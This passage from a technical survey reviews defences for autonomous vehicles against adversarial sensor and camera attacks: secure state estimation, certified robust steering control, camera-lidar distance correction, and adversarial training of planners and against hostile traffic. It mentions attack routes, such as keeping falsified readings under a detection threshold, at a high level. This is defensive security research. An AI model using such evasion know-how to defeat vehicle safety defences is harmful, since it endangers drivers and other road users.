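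Planning cannot make up for too few correct sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if any controller can stabilise a linear system despite an attack on its sensors, the system's true state can also be worked out. An engineer can therefore build an estimator that withstands the attack and connect it to an ordinary controller.

The proof assumes linear dynamics, sensors without noise and an attacker who attacks the same sensors throughout. With noise, even correct sensors differ slightly, so an attacker can hide small errors among these differences. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) extended the theory to noisy sensors and derived the best achievable limits on the remaining error.

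Finding the corrupted sensors can also take a lot of computation. If an attacker may control any 5 of 20 sensors, there are 15,504 possible sets of corrupted sensors. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) treats this search separately from estimating the vehicle's state. It also describes an earlier attack by some of its authors on the wheel-speed sensors of anti-lock brakes, which could make drivers lose control without physical tampering with the car.

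### Designing the controller for the largest perception error

A car that cannot detect attacks can drive as if it were always under attack. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far an attacker could shift a camera-based estimate and designs the steering for that whole range.

To estimate the road's grip, a network predicted the tyres' cornering stiffness from the camera image. Cornering stiffness describes how much sideways force the tyres produce as they begin to slip, and it is high on a dry road and low on snow. An attacker who makes snow look like dry asphalt can cause the car to drive too fast for the next bend.

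#### From a small image change to a small steering error

The first step limits the effect of the attack on the prediction. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise of strength σ to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the median prediction. If the attacker can change the image by at most r, the median for the clean image must lie between two percentiles of the predictions for the image the car received:

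lower percentile = Φ(−r/σ), upper percentile = Φ(r/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in colour value. The limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles when r is half of σ, and the 16th and 84th when r equals σ.

The network also makes errors without an attack. If these errors are never larger than β, extending the range by β at both ends ensures that it contains the true stiffness. Yang and colleagues state their range for the clean image, which a car under attack does not have, but the same inequality also gives a range from the attacked image.

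For example, suppose the two percentiles are 52,000 and 66,000 newtons per radian and β is 5,000. The true value then lies between 47,000 and 71,000. In the paper's table, this range includes the values for both light and heavy rain, so the car must be able to steer safely in either.

The controller combines ordinary feedback with a correction that continually adapts to the car's movements. Before driving on, the software chooses the highest speed at which this controller meets its stability requirements for every stiffness in the range. The theory then guarantees that the car's motion and steering stay within fixed limits of their ideal values. A wider range means a lower speed, and if no positive speed is safe, the car stops.

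#### What the vehicle tests showed

Yang and colleagues used images from CARLA and two datasets of real roads. They attacked the network with a standard white-box method, once to make the car drive too fast and once to make it drive too slowly.

Without the defence, attacks on the predicted stiffness gave an instability score of 200 in all three collections. With the defence, the score was zero (stable), and the permitted speed was at most about 1% lower than that of the undefended system without an attack.

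A second version classified the weather or road surface instead of predicting a number. The defence allowed the network to misclassify sun as rain, because that only made the car more careful, but not rain as sun. It reduced the instability score on CARLA images from 200 to 6.4 at the best noise setting. Some instability may have remained because the attack was larger than the guarantee allowed, but the paper is unclear about the scale of its attack sizes.

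The version that predicted a number was more stable but also much slower. Even without an attack or defence, its permitted speed on CARLA images was 16.8 (the paper does not state the unit), compared with 29.4 for the version that classified the weather. Some of the speed lost in exchange for stability may therefore come from the choice of version.

The guarantee applies to any attacker who stays within the size limit, including one who knows how the defence works. But the limit is small, with certified values of r from about 0.6 to 2.3. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this method, changing a 10 by 10 pixel square by 0.5 in each colour gives r = 8.7. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes to the image but not a clearly visible patch.

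The defence also covers only the road's grip. The controller assumes that the car's estimated position in the lane is correct, so the defence would not have helped OpenPilot against a patch that shifted the perceived lane. The uncertainty-aware lane centring described earlier addressed that attack but did not guarantee a limit on the error.

The test images came from fixed collections and did not change as the car moved, so this was not a full closed-loop test. This matters less for grip than for lane position, because moving half a metre to the left barely changes how the weather looks.

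### Correcting a distance when two sensors disagree

RACF, the defence that helped a scale-model car stop at a stop sign, uses the gap between the camera and lidar distances to calculate how much to rely on a corrected distance:

gap = |camera distance − lidar distance|

w = (gap − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold), kept between 0 and 1

distance used = (1 − w) × camera distance + w × corrected distance

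The full version also raises w to a power, which changes how quickly the correction takes over. In an invented example, the thresholds are 0.2 m and 0.6 m, the camera measures 2.5 m and the lidar measures 2.1 m. The gap is 0.4 m, so w is 0.5. If the corrected distance is 2.0 m, the car uses 2.25 m.

To produce the corrected distance, a general forecasting model called Chronos predicts the distance from recent measurements, and a tiny network with 921 parameters calculates the correction. The network's training also included the rule that the distance to a sign should shrink in line with the car's speed. The system does not take the distance straight from the lidar because the lidar returned too few points on this small car to measure distance well.

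Tsai and colleagues first tested the method on recorded drives with falsified camera distances. Under the strongest attack, its typical error was 0.32 m, compared with 0.45 m for a standard filter that combines sensor data over time, 0.50 m for the best pure forecast and 0.60 m for the lidar alone.

In closed loop, the correction also cut the average braking delay with the patch from 2.65 seconds to 0.19 seconds, close to the 0.16 seconds measured without an attack. These averages include only successful stops, and the undefended car made only five of those when it faced the patch. The number of trials is unclear, because ten runs with two stops each would give 20 stops, not the 30 reported.

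The method depends on recent good data, which helps explain its failures against three-second patches. The forecast looks only 0.32 seconds ahead, and as an attack continues, falsified measurements replace more and more of the history the forecast relies on.

The condition on corrupted sensors implies that a car with only two distance sensors cannot tell which one is wrong. RACF assumes the camera is wrong, so if an attacker falsified the lidar instead, the software would change a correct camera distance. The researchers tested neither this case nor an attacker who knew the thresholds. Such an attacker could keep the gap between the two readings just below the lower threshold, and the false distance would pass through unchanged.

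The same threshold also limits the effect on normal driving, because the correction stays off while the sensors agree. But the closed-loop trials included no runs of the defended car without a patch, so they did not measure how often it would brake wrongly or late in that case. A processing cycle took 49 milliseconds on a separate server, and a full-size car at 20 m/s would travel almost a metre in that time.

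### Training the planner on disturbed data

Adversarial training shows a network attacks while it is still learning. MA2T, an early version for end-to-end planners, comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. It alternates between two searches:

minimise over the network's weights: [ maximise over the noise: total error ]

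In MA2T, an inner search finds harmful noise of limited size, and an outer search adjusts the network to cope with it. UniAD, one of the two planners tested, passes data from tracking and mapping to forecasting and then to planning. MA2T adds noise to the camera images and to the data that pass between these parts. It chooses all the noise to increase the planner's total error, because noise aimed at each part separately might have conflicting effects.

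Training also adjusts the weight given to each part's error so that no part improves at the expense of the others. For UniAD, training started from a finished planner and made three more passes through the data, each taking a day.

The table gives the average open-loop distance, in metres, between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds. The last column gives this distance under an attack that disturbs the data inside the network and directly targets the plan.

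| Planner | Clean images | Strongest image attack | Attack inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 1.08 | 2.55 | 5.97 |
| UniAD, after MA2T | 1.28 | 1.78 | 2.48 |
| VAD, original | 0.73 | 1.35 | 1.95 |
| VAD, after MA2T | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.59 |

UniAD became considerably more resistant to attack, while its error on clean images rose by 0.20 m. VAD's error on clean images rose by 0.35 m, but its error under the strongest image attack fell by only 0.11 m. The trained VAD planned closer to the human path under two weaker attacks than on clean images, so those attacks were hardly a severe test.

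Zhang's group designed the attack on the planner's internal data, and two others like it, with the defence in mind. This is a stronger check than most defences in this field receive. However, an attacker with a patch or a screen could not alter that data, and the researchers ran these attacks only in open loop.

The closed-loop test in CARLA added one fixed noise pattern to every image. This lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. After MA2T, the score under attack was 35.4. The paper's text gives this last score as 26.9, which would mean almost no improvement, but the scores for individual driving tasks in its table fit 35.4 better.

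UniAD's score fell only from 39.4 to 37.9 under attack, so there was little lost performance for a defence to recover. The controller may partly explain the small drop, because Zhang and colleagues connected both planners to CARLA with software from Bench2Drive, whose steering rule accounts for much of UniAD's score on that benchmark.

Chance may also have affected the results. After training, UniAD succeeded in 27% of emergency-braking tasks under attack, compared with 15% for the original planner without an attack. Resistance to noise alone would not explain that. The researchers also did not report closed-loop drives of the trained planners on clean images, or describe a new noise pattern optimised against them, which an attacker who knew about the training would try first.

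Attacks have also changed since then. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) altered one frame in ten, and SimLingo then completed on average only 17% of each route across ten closed-loop routes. They did not test a defence such as MA2T.

### Training against traffic that learns

A planner can also train against hostile drivers. In the KG-ASG tests, only the attacking vehicles adapted between attempts. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), lets both sides learn in closed loop. It treats training as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses:

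maximise over the planner: [ minimise over the hostile traffic: driving reward ]

Training alternates between the traffic, which learns to cause dangerous situations for the current planner, and the planner, which learns to handle them. For example, if the planner follows other cars too closely, the traffic may learn to brake suddenly. Once the planner leaves a larger gap, sudden braking stops working and the traffic may learn to cut into the gap instead. A fixed collection of dangerous scenes would include this second step only if someone had thought of it in advance.

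The training improved both reinforcement-learning agents and motion planners in various rare, dangerous situations. The paper's theoretical analysis also links the training objective to a lower bound on how well a planner would do in such situations on real roads.

Of these defences, ADV-0 comes closest to training against an informed attacker, because its traffic keeps adapting to the planner. But as the planner learns to handle the latest traffic, it may lose the ability to handle earlier versions. A fair test would therefore use newly trained hostile traffic that was not part of the planner's training. It would also include ordinary traffic, because a planner that treats every driver as hostile may wait too long at junctions.

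ADV-0's training needs a high-fidelity simulator running throughout, which limits its scale. It covers only what other vehicles do and assumes the planner knows where they are. To include attacks on cameras, the simulator might have to calculate how each small change to an object alters the image and, through it, the car's driving. The paper describes this as a difficult open problem. ADV-0 therefore cannot yet prepare a planner for a vehicle like JackZebra's, which attacks through the camera.
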